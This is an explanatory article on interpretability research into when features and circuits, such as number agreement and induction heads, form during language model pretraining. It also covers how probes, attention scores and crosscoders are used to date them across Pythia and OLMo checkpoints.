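# When features form during language model training, and what their order says about why they form

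## Why would a model learn a feature that the next token does not require?

A language model is a program that takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each token gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers first train a model on this task alone, but the resulting models also represent much that the next token does not require, such as grammatical facts about words further back in the sentence. Developers can save copies of a model as it trains, so researchers can find out roughly when such a property first appears inside it, which may help explain why it is there.

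### Training and the inside of a transformer

Training begins with random parameters, the numbers that determine what the model computes. The training program runs the model over real text and scores it only on its prediction of the next token. The loss at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. In lecture slides, Heintz (2026) derives this loss from the aim of making the training text as probable as possible under the model. The gradient of the loss gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Each gradient step changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and a training run consists of many thousands of these steps. A checkpoint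 is a copy of the parameters from one of these steps.

Almost all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which has 2,048 entries in Pythia-1B, a small open model with 16 layers. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, as an article in the online series Transformer Circuits Thread describes. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions but not from later ones, and neurons, which transform the information already at the current position. The layer applies the same parameters at every position, so it performs the same computation at the tenth token and the eleventh, on different inputs.

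A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in these internal vectors. Projecting the vector onto that direction gives the feature's value. Grammatical number is a well-studied case. In Gemma 2B, a small Google model, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found an attention head that writes the subject's number along one direction, and neurons that use it to promote singular or plural verbs. They located the direction with English sentences, but adding it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with a singular subject also made the model prefer the plural verb. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports a single axis for verb number in models from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, up to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion. Reflecting a model's internal state across that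 axis reverses its choice between singular and plural verbs.

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) isolated a circuit for number agreement in Pythia-1B. Ten neurons at the subject pass on its number, one attention head carries the number to the position just before the verb, and eight neurons there turn it into a preference for "is" or "are". When they replaced the activity of these 19 components with its average, the gap in log probability between the right and the wrong verb shrank by 78%.

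When researchers don't know the circuit, they often look for a feature by training a probe, a simple and usually linear model, to predict a property from another model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

### Plurality where no verb can follow

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" to explain why agreement is a good test of grammatical knowledge. The verb has to agree with "keys", not with the nearer noun, "cabinet". According to *Under the Hood* (2018), a model must therefore detect the number of the subject, store it across the words in between and match it to the right verb. At "cabinet", the model can use the feature "plural subject" to predict the next token, which may be "is" or "are".

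After "The keys to", the subject's number hardly helps predict the next token. That token could be "the", "my" or "success", but it can't be a verb that agrees with "keys". Yet models seem to represent the subject's number at such positions. Yao and colleagues found neurons in Pythia-1B that carry part of the agreement signal at the preposition. Ferrando and Costa-jussà swapped activations between singular and plural versions of a sentence and found that, in Gemma's middle layers, words between the subject and the verb take up information from the subject.

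*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) calls a feature useless for next-token prediction at a given point if some optimal predictor of the next token could do without it. An optimal predictor must give the right probability to every possible next token. Plurality is therefore useful at "keys", because "are" could have come next, even though the actual next token is "to", which has no singular or plural form. The plurality of "roses" is useful at "vase" for the same reason in another sentence from Linzen and colleagues, "The roses in the vase by the door are red". At "to", plurality is only approximately useless, since "key to" and "keys to" probably have slightly different continuations.

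It was not obvious that next-token prediction would produce a reliable number feature. Linzen and colleagues trained a recurrent network, an older design, to predict the next word, and it did worse than chance on the harder agreement cases. They concluded that the next-word signal was too weak for such dependencies. Transformers have overturned that conclusion. The finished Pythia-1B, which was trained only to predict the next token, chose the right verb for both members of 94.8% of the sentence pairs that Yao and colleagues tested. Models can also represent information other than number before they need it. In models trained to find paths through a graph, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the computation before each output carried information about tokens well beyond the next one. The next-token signal is evidently rich enough to produce such features, but it is still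 unclear how it leads a model to represent plurality at "to".

### Three explanations

The feature may be an intermediate result that a later step uses to produce the model's output. The standard example is a pair of attention heads that continue "A 0 B 1 A" with "0". In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "0" now also holds "preceded by A". In a later layer, an induction head at the final "A" attends to the position holding that information and copies its token, "0", to the output. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, presume that neither head lowers the loss on its own. Plurality at "to" would be an intermediate result if a head at "cabinet" collected it from there. This is plausible as a secondary route. The main route in Pythia-1B runs directly from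 the subject to the position before the verb, but Gemma's number head spreads its attention broadly over the sentence.

A second possibility is that plurality can be read at "to" only because it correlates with something else the model represents there. A previous-token head may copy the word "keys" into the position of "to", where it helps to predict what usually follows "keys to". A probe could then recover plurality from the copied word, even if no part of the model ever extracts it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) provide a possible example in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using small transformers that they trained on nested brackets. A probe could read nesting depth with a correlation of 0.67 on harder versions of the task, and erasing the directions it used did not reduce the model's accuracy. The example is uncertain, however, because intervening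 on the inputs to attention showed that the same directions help to determine where the model attends.

Finally, the feature may be a by-product of parameter sharing. The model has to gather the subject's number at "cabinet", and it uses the same parameters at "to", so it will also encode the number there unless something switches that computation off. Rofin and colleagues describe this as a transfer between positions, in which the model learns a feature where it is useful and then encodes it elsewhere too.

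### Three routes for the training signal

These explanations concern the finished model, but we can also ask which part of the training signal built the feature. Prediction errors at every position contribute to the gradient, and Rofin and colleagues sort these contributions by the path they take relative to one chosen place in the network. Here, that place is the residual stream at "to" in some middle layer.

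In direct learning, the training signal comes from predicting the immediate next token. If the contents of the residual stream at "to" affect how well the model predicts "the", the gradient of that error flows back through them and adjusts the parameters that produced them. This signal should contribute almost nothing to learning to represent plurality at "to".

In pre-caching, the training signal for a feature comes from later predictions that attend back to the feature's position. When the model predicts "are" after "cabinet", an attention head at "cabinet" may read from the residual stream at "to". The gradient then flows back along the same path and strengthens whatever at "to" made "are" more probable. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced the term and contrasts pre-caching with breadcrumbs, which are features that help the present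 prediction and happen to be the ones that later predictions can use. The plural feature at "keys" fits the description of a breadcrumb well.

Circuit sharing is all the remaining training signal, which never passes through the stream at "to" but changes parameters that are also used there. For example, a training sentence that begins "The keys are" contains no "to", but it improves the parameters that register plural subjects, and the model uses those parameters at every position of every sentence.

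Rofin and colleagues prove that these contributions add up to the entire gradient for any layer and position, but how each contribution is labeled depends on the layer and position chosen. For example, the contribution from the prediction after "keys" counts as direct learning for a feature at "keys" but as circuit sharing for a feature at "to".

### Role and origin are different questions

"By-product of sharing" and "circuit sharing" are easy to confuse. Calling a feature a by-product of sharing means that it has no role at that position in the finished model, while circuit sharing is a route by which signal reaches a feature during training. A feature that forms through circuit sharing becomes an intermediate computation if later heads come to use it. An incidental correlate, by contrast, may have had no training signal of its own. In the example, the gradient trained the model to copy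 "keys", and plurality came with the word.

The table crosses the two classifications, with a possible case for each combination.

| Role in the finished model | Direct learning | Pre-caching | Circuit sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate computation | Plurality at "keys" helps to predict a verb there, and a head at "cabinet" reuses it | Plurality forms at "to" because a head at "cabinet" draws on it | Parameters trained elsewhere put plurality at "to", and a head at "cabinet" comes to draw on it |
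| Incidental correlate | A copy of "keys" helps to predict the token after "to" | A copy of "keys" at "to" helps a later prediction | A head trained to copy words elsewhere also copies "keys" to "to" |
| By-product of sharing | No case: plurality would have a use at "to" | No case: a later position would have a use for it | Parameters that gather the subject's number at "cabinet" also do so at "to", and nothing draws on it |

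Leaving cells without a case assumes that the use that produced the signal still exists, but a feature could outlast its use. If that use does still exist, evidence of pre-caching rules out the feature being a by-product, while evidence of circuit sharing is compatible with all three roles. Knowing a feature's role also doesn't establish its origin, because an intermediate computation can arise from direct learning alone, with no signal from the later step that uses it.

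### What each explanation seems to predict about time

Checkpoints also show the order in which features appear. Singh and colleagues caution that analyses of checkpoints give only correlational evidence, so the following are hypotheses about what we should see if an explanation is right.

An intermediate computation should form no later than whatever depends on it. For example, the previous-token head should appear before the induction head, though the two may appear together if neither is useful alone. Similarly, the model should start storing plurality at "to" no later than it forms the head that reads plurality from there. It could learn to choose "are" correctly before either of these forms, by taking number directly from "keys".

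A feature that is only an incidental correlate of something else the model learns should appear when that other thing does. If plurality is readable at "to" only because the model copies "keys" there, a probe should start to detect it when the copying starts, even if the model still chooses between singular and plural verbs at random.

If plurality is represented at "to" only as a by-product of learning to represent it at "cabinet", where it helps predict the next token, it should appear at "to" at the same time as at "cabinet" or soon afterwards. The model uses the same parameters at both positions, so the delay may be shorter than the interval between two checkpoints. If plurality appeared at "to" long before "cabinet", that would count against this explanation, though not decisively, because "to" comes right after "keys" and a partly formed attention head may be able to attend one word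 back before it can attend three words back.

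## How is a feature given a date?

To date a feature, researchers measure it in successive checkpoints and decide which point on the resulting curve counts as its appearance. The date therefore depends on which checkpoints the developers saved, what the researchers measured and which point they chose.

### Which checkpoints exist

Much of this work uses Pythia, a set of models that the research group EleutherAI trained for studies of this kind. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on a large collection of English text called the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Each training step processes 2,097,152 tokens (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens), and a run of 143,000 steps covers about 300 billion tokens. Models of all sizes trained on the same version of the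 Pile see the same text in the same order, so if a feature appears at step 1000 in one size and at step 5000 in another, different data can't be the reason.

The developers kept 154 checkpoints of each model: the random starting point, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step. The checkpoints are close together at the very start, but there are none between step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) and step 1000 (2.10 billion tokens). Several of the changes discussed below happen in that gap.

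Other suites have their first public checkpoints later in training. OLMo 1B and OLMoE are open models trained on about 3 trillion and 5 trillion tokens. According to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), OLMo 1B's first public checkpoint comes after 2 billion tokens and OLMoE's after 20 billion. Pythia, by comparison, has 20 checkpoints from before 20 billion tokens. Xu found induction heads in OLMoE's first checkpoint, so we only know that they formed sometime in the first 20 billion tokens.

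By 2026, researchers could also use OLMo-2-7B, which differs from Pythia in architecture, tokenizer and training recipe. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 of its public checkpoints alongside three Pythia models. Most datings use a single training run, but *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses ten Pythia runs at each model size, each starting from different random parameters, so researchers can see how much a date varies by chance.

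### Probes and outputs can give different dates

The simplest way to date a feature is with a probe. Researchers train a new probe on each checkpoint's activations, for example to tell whether the subject is singular or plural after "The keys to the cabinet", and plot its accuracy against the training step. Because the probe itself learns, it needs controls. He et al. tested their probes on nouns that were not in the probes' training examples. They also trained probes on the untrained model, on the prompt's tokens alone and on random numbers. The untrained model is the most important control for dating because a network with random parameters can preserve enough of the input for a probe to succeed, so only the gain over that baseline reflects training. Even with these controls, a probe shows only when the information becomes available.

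Alternatively, researchers can date the behavior by finding the checkpoint at which the model starts to give "are" a higher probability than "is" after a plural subject. In Pythia-6.9B, He et al. found that a probe for the subject's number was nearly perfect by step 512, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance.

They trace the difference to the last operation in the model. To score a token $v$, the model multiplies its final hidden vector $h$ by a vector $w_v$ that belongs to that token. The vectors for all tokens make up the unembedding matrix, or readout, and the model has to learn these as well. If $h'$ and $w'_v$ are the same two vectors at a later checkpoint, the score has changed by

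$$h' \cdot w'_v - h \cdot w_v = (h' - h) \cdot w_v + h' \cdot (w'_v - w_v)$$

The first term on the right comes from the change in the hidden vector and the second from the change in the readout. Someone who sees only the outputs can't tell the two terms apart.

To separate the effect of the hidden vectors from that of the readout, He and colleagues kept the vectors fixed and swapped in the readout of another checkpoint. At step 1000, Pythia-1B chose the right verb in 80% of simple agreement items with its own readout and in 92.5% with the readout of the finished model. This gain is fragile, however, since accuracy fell to 56.6% when they rotated the final readout to match the earlier one as closely as possible.

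The same researchers found better evidence that the readout affects the date by training 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. They compared what a probe could tell about the next token's frequency class with what the model's outputs expressed. The gap closed by step 1024 at the normal learning rate and at four times that rate, but only by step 2048 at a quarter of it. Each model was small and trained only once, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown. The lag seems to be a problem mainly for early dates. In Pythia, the readout changes most between steps 512 and 1600, and afterwards the outputs catch up with the probes on several tasks.

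### Scoring attention heads

For a circuit made of attention heads, researchers can measure where each head attends. Xu built 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each containing a random pair A B and ending in a second A. At that last token, an induction head should attend to B. Because the tokens are random, a head can't find B by knowing which words usually go together. Xu scores each head by dividing its attention on B by what B would receive if the head spread its attention evenly, so a score of 1 means no preference. Xu counts a head as an induction head if it scores at least 50.

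The threshold of 50 is a convention, but Xu checked how far it lies above chance by scoring the heads again with a random position in place of B. At five checkpoints of Pythia-1B, from step 1000 to the end of training, 99% of these chance scores were below about 2, so the same threshold can be used throughout that period. The threshold is also strict. At step 1000, 20 heads already scored above the chance level for that checkpoint, and counting all of them would give a larger circuit, perhaps with an earlier date.

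### Following one feature through training

A sparse autoencoder can find features without labels, whereas probes and attention scores find only what researchers have decided to look for. The autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Each direction is a candidate feature, which researchers interpret by looking at the text that activates it most.

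Separate autoencoders trained on each checkpoint produce separate dictionaries, so feature 500 in one is unrelated to feature 500 in the next. Researchers have to match features afterwards, by their directions or by the text that activates them. He et al. call this matching error-prone, because dictionaries that start from different random seeds learn partly different features. If a feature has no match at an earlier checkpoint, it may not have formed yet, or the earlier dictionary may have missed it. Matching by direction is also unreliable early in training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu et al., 2025) found that most features in Pythia turn sharply around step 1000, so their directions before and after are almost at right angles.

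A crosscoder learns one dictionary for all checkpoints together, so features don't have to be matched between checkpoints. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note, introduced the method as a way to compare layers and models. Ge and colleagues applied it to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They ran the same text through all 32 checkpoints of each model and recorded the activations at a middle layer.

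Let $a^\theta(x)$ be the activation vector at checkpoint $\theta$ for a token $x$ in its context. The encoder combines the vectors from all the checkpoints into a single list of feature activations:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{enc}\, a^\theta(x) + b_{enc}\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets weak activations to zero. A separate decoder for each checkpoint then reconstructs that checkpoint's vector from the shared list:

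$$\hat a^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{dec}\, f(x) + b^\theta_{dec}$$

The crosscoder's parameters come from minimizing

$$L(x) = \sum_\theta \lVert a^\theta(x) - \hat a^\theta(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\theta \sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert W^\theta_{dec,i}\rVert\big)$$

The first sum is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is a sparsity penalty that keeps the number of active features small. Lindsey and colleagues use an $\Omega$ that leaves its input unchanged, which makes the second sum an L1 penalty. Ge and colleagues use a function that levels off, so it penalizes a very strong feature only slightly more than a moderately strong one.

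Feature $i$ has the same activation $f_i(x)$ at every checkpoint, but a separate decoder vector $W^\theta_{dec,i}$ for each one. Suppose the feature responds to plural subjects, and the model has no such feature at step 64. A long decoder vector for step 64 would add an error to the reconstruction at every plural subject and raise the penalty, so minimizing the loss shrinks the vector towards zero. At step 10,000, if the activations do contain the feature, a longer vector reduces the reconstruction error by more than it raises the penalty. Researchers therefore use the length of the vector, called the decoder norm, as a measure of the feature's strength at that checkpoint.

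Only the shape of the resulting curve is meaningful, because doubling a feature's activations and halving all its decoder vectors would change neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. Ge and colleagues therefore rescale each curve to a maximum of 1 when they plot it. They also tested whether the decoder norm reflects a feature's strength. For each feature in a small crosscoder, they trained a linear probe at every checkpoint to predict from the model's activations whether the feature was active. Across checkpoints, the probe's error fell as the norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87. The norm therefore tracks how easily a linear probe can read the feature, though the test doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

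As Lindsey and colleagues explain, crosscoders also assume that a feature is the same over time if it activates on the same data. This helps them track a feature even when its direction changes. But if a detector for plural nouns gradually narrows into a detector for plural subjects, the crosscoder may record one feature fading and another appearing, with a separate date for each.

### Dating when a feature begins to matter

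A feature can be present before it affects the output. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, devised a measure of that effect for crosscoder features, which they applied to models with about a billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families. For a prompt $x$ with a right and a wrong continuation, such as "are" and "is", they take

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{wrong} \mid x) - \log p(\text{right} \mid x)$$

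The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the value of $m$ after setting the feature to zero, minus its value before. It is positive if the feature had been helping the model to choose the right word. The relative indirect effect compares two checkpoints, $c_1$ and $c_2$:

$$\text{RelIE}_i = \frac{|IE_i^{c_2}|}{|IE_i^{c_1}| + |IE_i^{c_2}|}$$

If removing a feature changes $m$ by 0.1 at the first checkpoint and by 0.3 at the second, its relative indirect effect is 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75. With three checkpoints, the measure gives each checkpoint's share of the total change. In Pythia-1B, a feature for plural nouns that denote people, such as "scientists", had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. It evidently became important for agreement between 1 and 4 billion tokens.

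The shares don't show how large the effects are, so Bayazit and colleagues first select the features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. Taking absolute values also hides the sign, so a feature that hurts at one checkpoint and helps equally at another would get 0.5, just like one that helps equally at both. The effects are estimated from gradients because removing every feature in turn would take too long. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates don't guarantee a causal relationship.

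### Why a crosscoder may date a feature too late

Crosscoders can also make a feature look absent from a model that has it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, comparing the base model of Gemma 2 2B with the version trained further for chat. A crosscoder with the L1 penalty produced 3,176 features that seemed specific to the chat model, because their decoder vectors for the base model were almost zero. Most of these features were also present in the base model.

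The researchers identify two causes, complete shrinkage and latent decoupling. In complete shrinkage, a feature is weaker in the base model, and the penalty can shrink its decoder vector there to zero even though the feature would have improved the reconstruction. The lost information ends up in the reconstruction error. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the same concept in the base model from a different combination of features.

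Their test for both, latent scaling, takes a feature's direction in the chat model and finds the multiple of it that best explains the base model's activations:

$$\beta^{base}_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d^{chat}_j - h^{base}(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $d^{chat}_j$ is the feature's decoder vector for the chat model and $h^{base}(x)$ is the base model's activation. The ratio of $\beta^{base}_j$ to the corresponding value for the chat model is near 0 for a feature that really is specific to the chat model, and near 1 for one equally present in both. Applying the test separately to the reconstruction and to its error shows which of the two problems has occurred.

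To fix this, Minder and colleagues recommend a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch of text and drops the penalty on decoder norms. With this rule, most of the features that appeared specific to the chat model passed the test. They also had a clearer effect when the researchers added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Adding the half of the features with the most chat-specific norms closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens, compared with 6% for the other half.

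These experiments compare a model before and after chat training, but the same mechanism could distort dates from pretraining checkpoints. Complete shrinkage happens to weak features, and an emerging feature is weak at first, so its decoder norm might stay near zero for some time after it begins to form. The relative indirect effect wouldn't correct this, because if the decoder vector at an early checkpoint is zero, removing the feature changes nothing there. Bayazit and colleagues use the L1 penalty, so this applies to their crosscoders. The function that Ge and colleagues use spares strong features but still penalizes weak ones. One couldn't simply apply latent scaling to early checkpoints either, because it assumes that the later direction also fits the earlier model, and directions in Pythia rotate at around step 1000.

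### Turning a curve into a date

Each of these instruments produces a curve, and there are several ways to pick a date from it. The table shows Xu's induction scores for head 4 in layer 4 of Pythia-1B (L4·H4, counting from zero), the attention head with the highest induction score in the finished model.

| Step | Tokens (billions) | Induction score |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 0.54 | 0.2 |
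| 512 | 1.07 | 3.9 |
| 3,000 | 6.29 | 171.8 |
| 10,000 | 20.97 | 150.7 |
| 38,000 | 79.69 | 147.9 |
| 143,000 | 299.89 | 181.6 |

The token counts here are the step number multiplied by 2,097,152. Xu's list of checkpoints gives half the correct token count for steps 8 and 64, but both steps come well before the head changes.

The most common definition of onset is the first checkpoint at which a measure crosses a fixed threshold. With Xu's threshold of 50, the onset of L4·H4 is step 3000. A single noisy checkpoint can make the onset too early under this rule. To date when word categories become readable from the readout, He and colleagues therefore require the probe's accuracy to stay above the threshold for three checkpoints in a row. The threshold also has to rise with the baseline, so theirs is 55% or five percentage points above the accuracy at the start of training, whichever is higher.

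One can instead date a feature to the first checkpoint at which its score reaches half its final value. For L4·H4, half the final value is 90.8, and the date is again step 3000. This rule adapts to the scale of each measure, which helps in comparing a probe's accuracy with an attention score. But the date can change if the developers train the model for longer, and the rule makes little sense for a feature that fades before training ends.

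Dating a feature by its peak gives a different answer, because the peak shows when the feature stopped growing, which may be long after it formed. L4·H4 scores highest at step 143,000, the last checkpoint, but it had reached 95% of that score by step 3000.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of models that learn to fill in masked words, dates changes by a "break", the point at which a curve accelerates most. For a curve $s(t)$ and a spacing $\Delta$ between measurements, the break is

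$$t^* = \arg\max_t \big\{[s(t+\Delta) - s(t)] - [s(t) - s(t-\Delta)]\big\}$$

This method needs no threshold. If the rows of the table are treated as evenly spaced, the score rises by 3.7 in the interval before step 512 and by 167.9 in the interval after it. The difference of 164.2 is the largest in the series, so the break is at step 512. This is the start of the rise, when the head still scores only 3.9. Breaks are also sensitive to noise and to the choice of $\Delta$, because they depend on differences between differences.

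The same head thus has an onset at 1, 6 or 300 billion tokens, depending on the definition. The definition can also affect comparisons between models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) measures how strongly heads in Pythia models attend to the previous token, and treats the onset of this behavior separately from its slope and peak. It defines the onset by how fast attention rises relative to the logarithm of the training step, and averages the result over thresholds from 0.01 to 0.3. The smallest models had a later onset, a shallower slope and a lower peak. A single high threshold on the attention itself would not have separated these differences, because a curve that rises slowly to a low peak crosses the threshold late even if it starts rising at the same time as the others.

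### An onset is an interval

L4·H4 scores 3.9 at step 512 and 171.8 at step 3000, so it crossed the threshold of 50 somewhere between those steps. Its onset therefore lies between 1.07 and 6.29 billion tokens, and "6 billion" is only the upper end of that range. The range is this wide because Xu examined ten checkpoints of the model and left out steps 1000 and 2000.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* estimates onset as the midpoint between the first checkpoint at which a model gives the right next token and the checkpoint before it. If a model fails at step 512 and first succeeds at the next checkpoint, step 1000, the estimated onset is step 756. The study finds the first successful checkpoint by binary search, repeatedly testing the middle checkpoint and discarding half of the range. This saves a lot of computation, but it can give the wrong date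 if the model succeeds, fails and then succeeds again.

A midpoint is convenient for averaging over many runs, but it doesn't make a single date more precise. Even with all 154 Pythia checkpoints, an onset near step 1000 is uncertain by about a factor of two, whereas one near step 100,000 is uncertain by about 1%. We can tell which of two features formed first only if, at some checkpoint, one has passed its threshold and the other has not. If both cross their thresholds between steps 512 and 1000, for example, we can't tell which came first.

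### Four dates for induction in Pythia

Reasonable dates for induction can be far apart. Xu's main results put it at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia-1B, because step 3000 is the first of their ten checkpoints with at least three heads above the threshold. But Xu also compared scores with chance at step 1000, where the highest induction score of any head was already 125. At least one head therefore met the definition of an induction head by 2.1 billion tokens, a third of the usual figure. Xu gives only the maximum score, so this head may not be L4·H4.

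The lower end of the interval is less clear. In Xu's analysis of which heads join and leave the circuit, no head passes the threshold before step 3000 on the main set of checkpoints. Together with the score at step 1000, that would put the first induction head between 1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens. This contradicts another result in the same paper, in which one of the three final heads passes by 0.5 billion tokens.

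Results from two smaller models support the date of 1 to 2 billion tokens or slightly later. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) tracks Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M through 22 checkpoints each. In both models, the previous-token score rises from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1000, and induction follows between 1 and 4 billion tokens.

Ge and colleagues date induction features much later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000 (21 to 210 billion tokens) in Pythia-6.9B.

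| Source | Model | What the date refers to | Criterion | Date (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, main results | Pythia-1B | Head L4·H4 | Score of 50 | 1.07 to 6.29 |
| Xu, comparison with chance | Pythia-1B | Highest-scoring head | Score of 50 | No later than 2.10 |
| *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* | Pythia-160M and 410M | Induction behavior of heads | Rise in score | 1 to 4 |
| Ge and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | 827 features at layer 16 | Decoder norm | Mostly 21 to 210 |

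The two dates for Pythia-1B differ because they come from different checkpoints. A measurement at step 1000 lowered the upper bound from 6.3 to 2.1 billion tokens. Checkpoint spacing can't explain the date for Pythia-6.9B, because Ge and colleagues used every available checkpoint up to step 9000 and could have seen induction features at step 1000 if most of them had been present.

Model size is also an unlikely explanation. All Pythia models see the same data at the same step. In the study of previous-token attention, the smallest models were the late ones, though the largest model in that study had only 410 million parameters.

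A more plausible reason is that the dates describe different things. An induction head can copy any token. The 827 features in Pythia-6.9B are directions in the residual stream that activate on the second A of a repeated pair AB in ordinary text and help to predict B. Many of them may be specific to certain kinds of words or contexts. One early head could supply information to features that continue to form for most of training. Also, the score at step 1000 is for the single best head, while "mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000" describes most of a large group, which may include a few features that formed much earlier.

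The criterion probably adds to the gap. Ge and colleagues read these dates from curves of the decoder norm, which may stay near zero while a feature is weak and can keep rising long after it has formed. To measure how much each difference contributes, researchers could score the attention heads of Pythia-6.9B at the 32 checkpoints used for the crosscoder. If induction heads are present there by step 1000, the late dates are due to the features and not to the larger model.

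## In what order do features and circuits form?

Most of the features that crosscoders find in Pythia begin to form around step 1000, after about 2 billion tokens. Ge and colleagues distinguish two groups of features by how their decoder norms change over 32 checkpoints. Initialization features exist in the untrained model and respond to specific tokens, which is possible because the model starts with a different random vector for each token. Their norms drop suddenly and recover around step 128, then slowly decline. Emergent features mostly begin to form around step 1000 and peak at many different times after that. Some form abruptly and others gradually, and some appear only late in training.

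The gap in Pythia's checkpoints just before step 1000 makes it unclear whether thousands of features start together or one after another over a billion tokens. But most seem to start early. Ge and colleagues count a feature as present when its decoder norm is above 0.3, and most emergent features in Pythia-160M are present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Twenty of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 10,000, so a feature that appeared at step 3000 and lasted to the end would be present at only 59% of all checkpoints. If emergent features are absent before step 1000, most must therefore have passed 0.3 by step 2000.

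The sharp turn in most features' directions also comes at around step 1000. These features then turn more slowly, and their final directions still resemble the ones they had just after the sharp turn.

### Previous-token features before induction features

Ge and colleagues used simple rules to pick out previous-token, induction and context-sensitive features in Pythia-6.9B. The 230 previous-token features, which respond to the token just before the current one, arise between about steps 1,000 and 5,000 (2 to 10 billion tokens). The 822 context-sensitive features mostly arise between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as do the induction features. Ge and colleagues describe a sequence from previous-token to induction to context-sensitive features, but they give the same range of steps for the last two, so the ranges only support putting previous-token features first.

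*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* finds that the attention heads of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M form in the same order, but much faster, with both kinds in place by 4 billion tokens.

Xu's results for OLMo 1B seem to show the reverse, with induction at 23 billion tokens and previous-token attention at 117 billion. But Xu's induction milestone requires only 3 heads, while the previous-token milestone requires 30, so the first previous-token head may still have come before the first induction head. In Pythia-1B and OLMoE, both milestones fall on the same checkpoint. The evidence that previous-token heads form first comes only from Pythia.

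### Do simpler features form earlier?

Ge and colleagues also tested whether complex features form later. They sampled 100 emergent features and had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of each from 1 to 5, based on the text that activated it most. More complex features tended to reach their peak decoder norm later (*r* = 0.309, *p* = 0.002).

The correlation is probably not due to chance, but it is weak. Squaring it gives 0.095, so differences in peak time account for less than 10% of the variance in complexity. With 100 features, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.48. The relative complexity of two features is therefore a poor guide to which peaked first. Random errors in the ratings would weaken the measured correlation, while a systematic bias in what Claude considers complex could raise or lower it. A later peak also doesn't imply a later start, since two features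 could both start forming at step 1000 and the more complex one could take longer to finish growing.

Ge and colleagues studied number agreement in Pythia-160M by looking for the features that contribute most to choosing the verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns formed first, including one specific to plural subjects. Then came a feature for compound subjects and for phrases that follow a noun and can separate it from its verb, such as "near the desk". Features that mark the end of such a phrase, where the verb is likely to follow, formed last.

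### From word fragments to grammatical classes

Bayazit and colleagues found a similar progression by comparing a few widely spaced checkpoints. They chose checkpoints near the largest changes in agreement accuracy or in the middle layer's activations. For each group of three checkpoints, they trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features and hand-labeled the ten features that affected agreement most at each checkpoint.

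In Pythia-1B, many of the features that matter after 1 billion tokens detect fragments of words, such as "-ans" in "vans" or "-ists" in "elitists". Features for broader classes, such as multi-word nouns and plural nouns for people, become important by 4 billion tokens. Features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", are present by 286 billion. The preposition feature has 99% of its total effect at that last checkpoint. OLMo 1B changes in a similar way over a longer period, and features for classes such as plural nouns for jobs continue to emerge up to 3 trillion tokens.

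The broader features don't entirely replace the narrow ones, and a feature for a single word can matter again at the end of training. A detector for the singular noun "woman" has 55% of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 10% at 4 billion and 34% at 286 billion. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are somewhat subjective, and they found features from early checkpoints harder to interpret. This could make early features look less abstract than they are.

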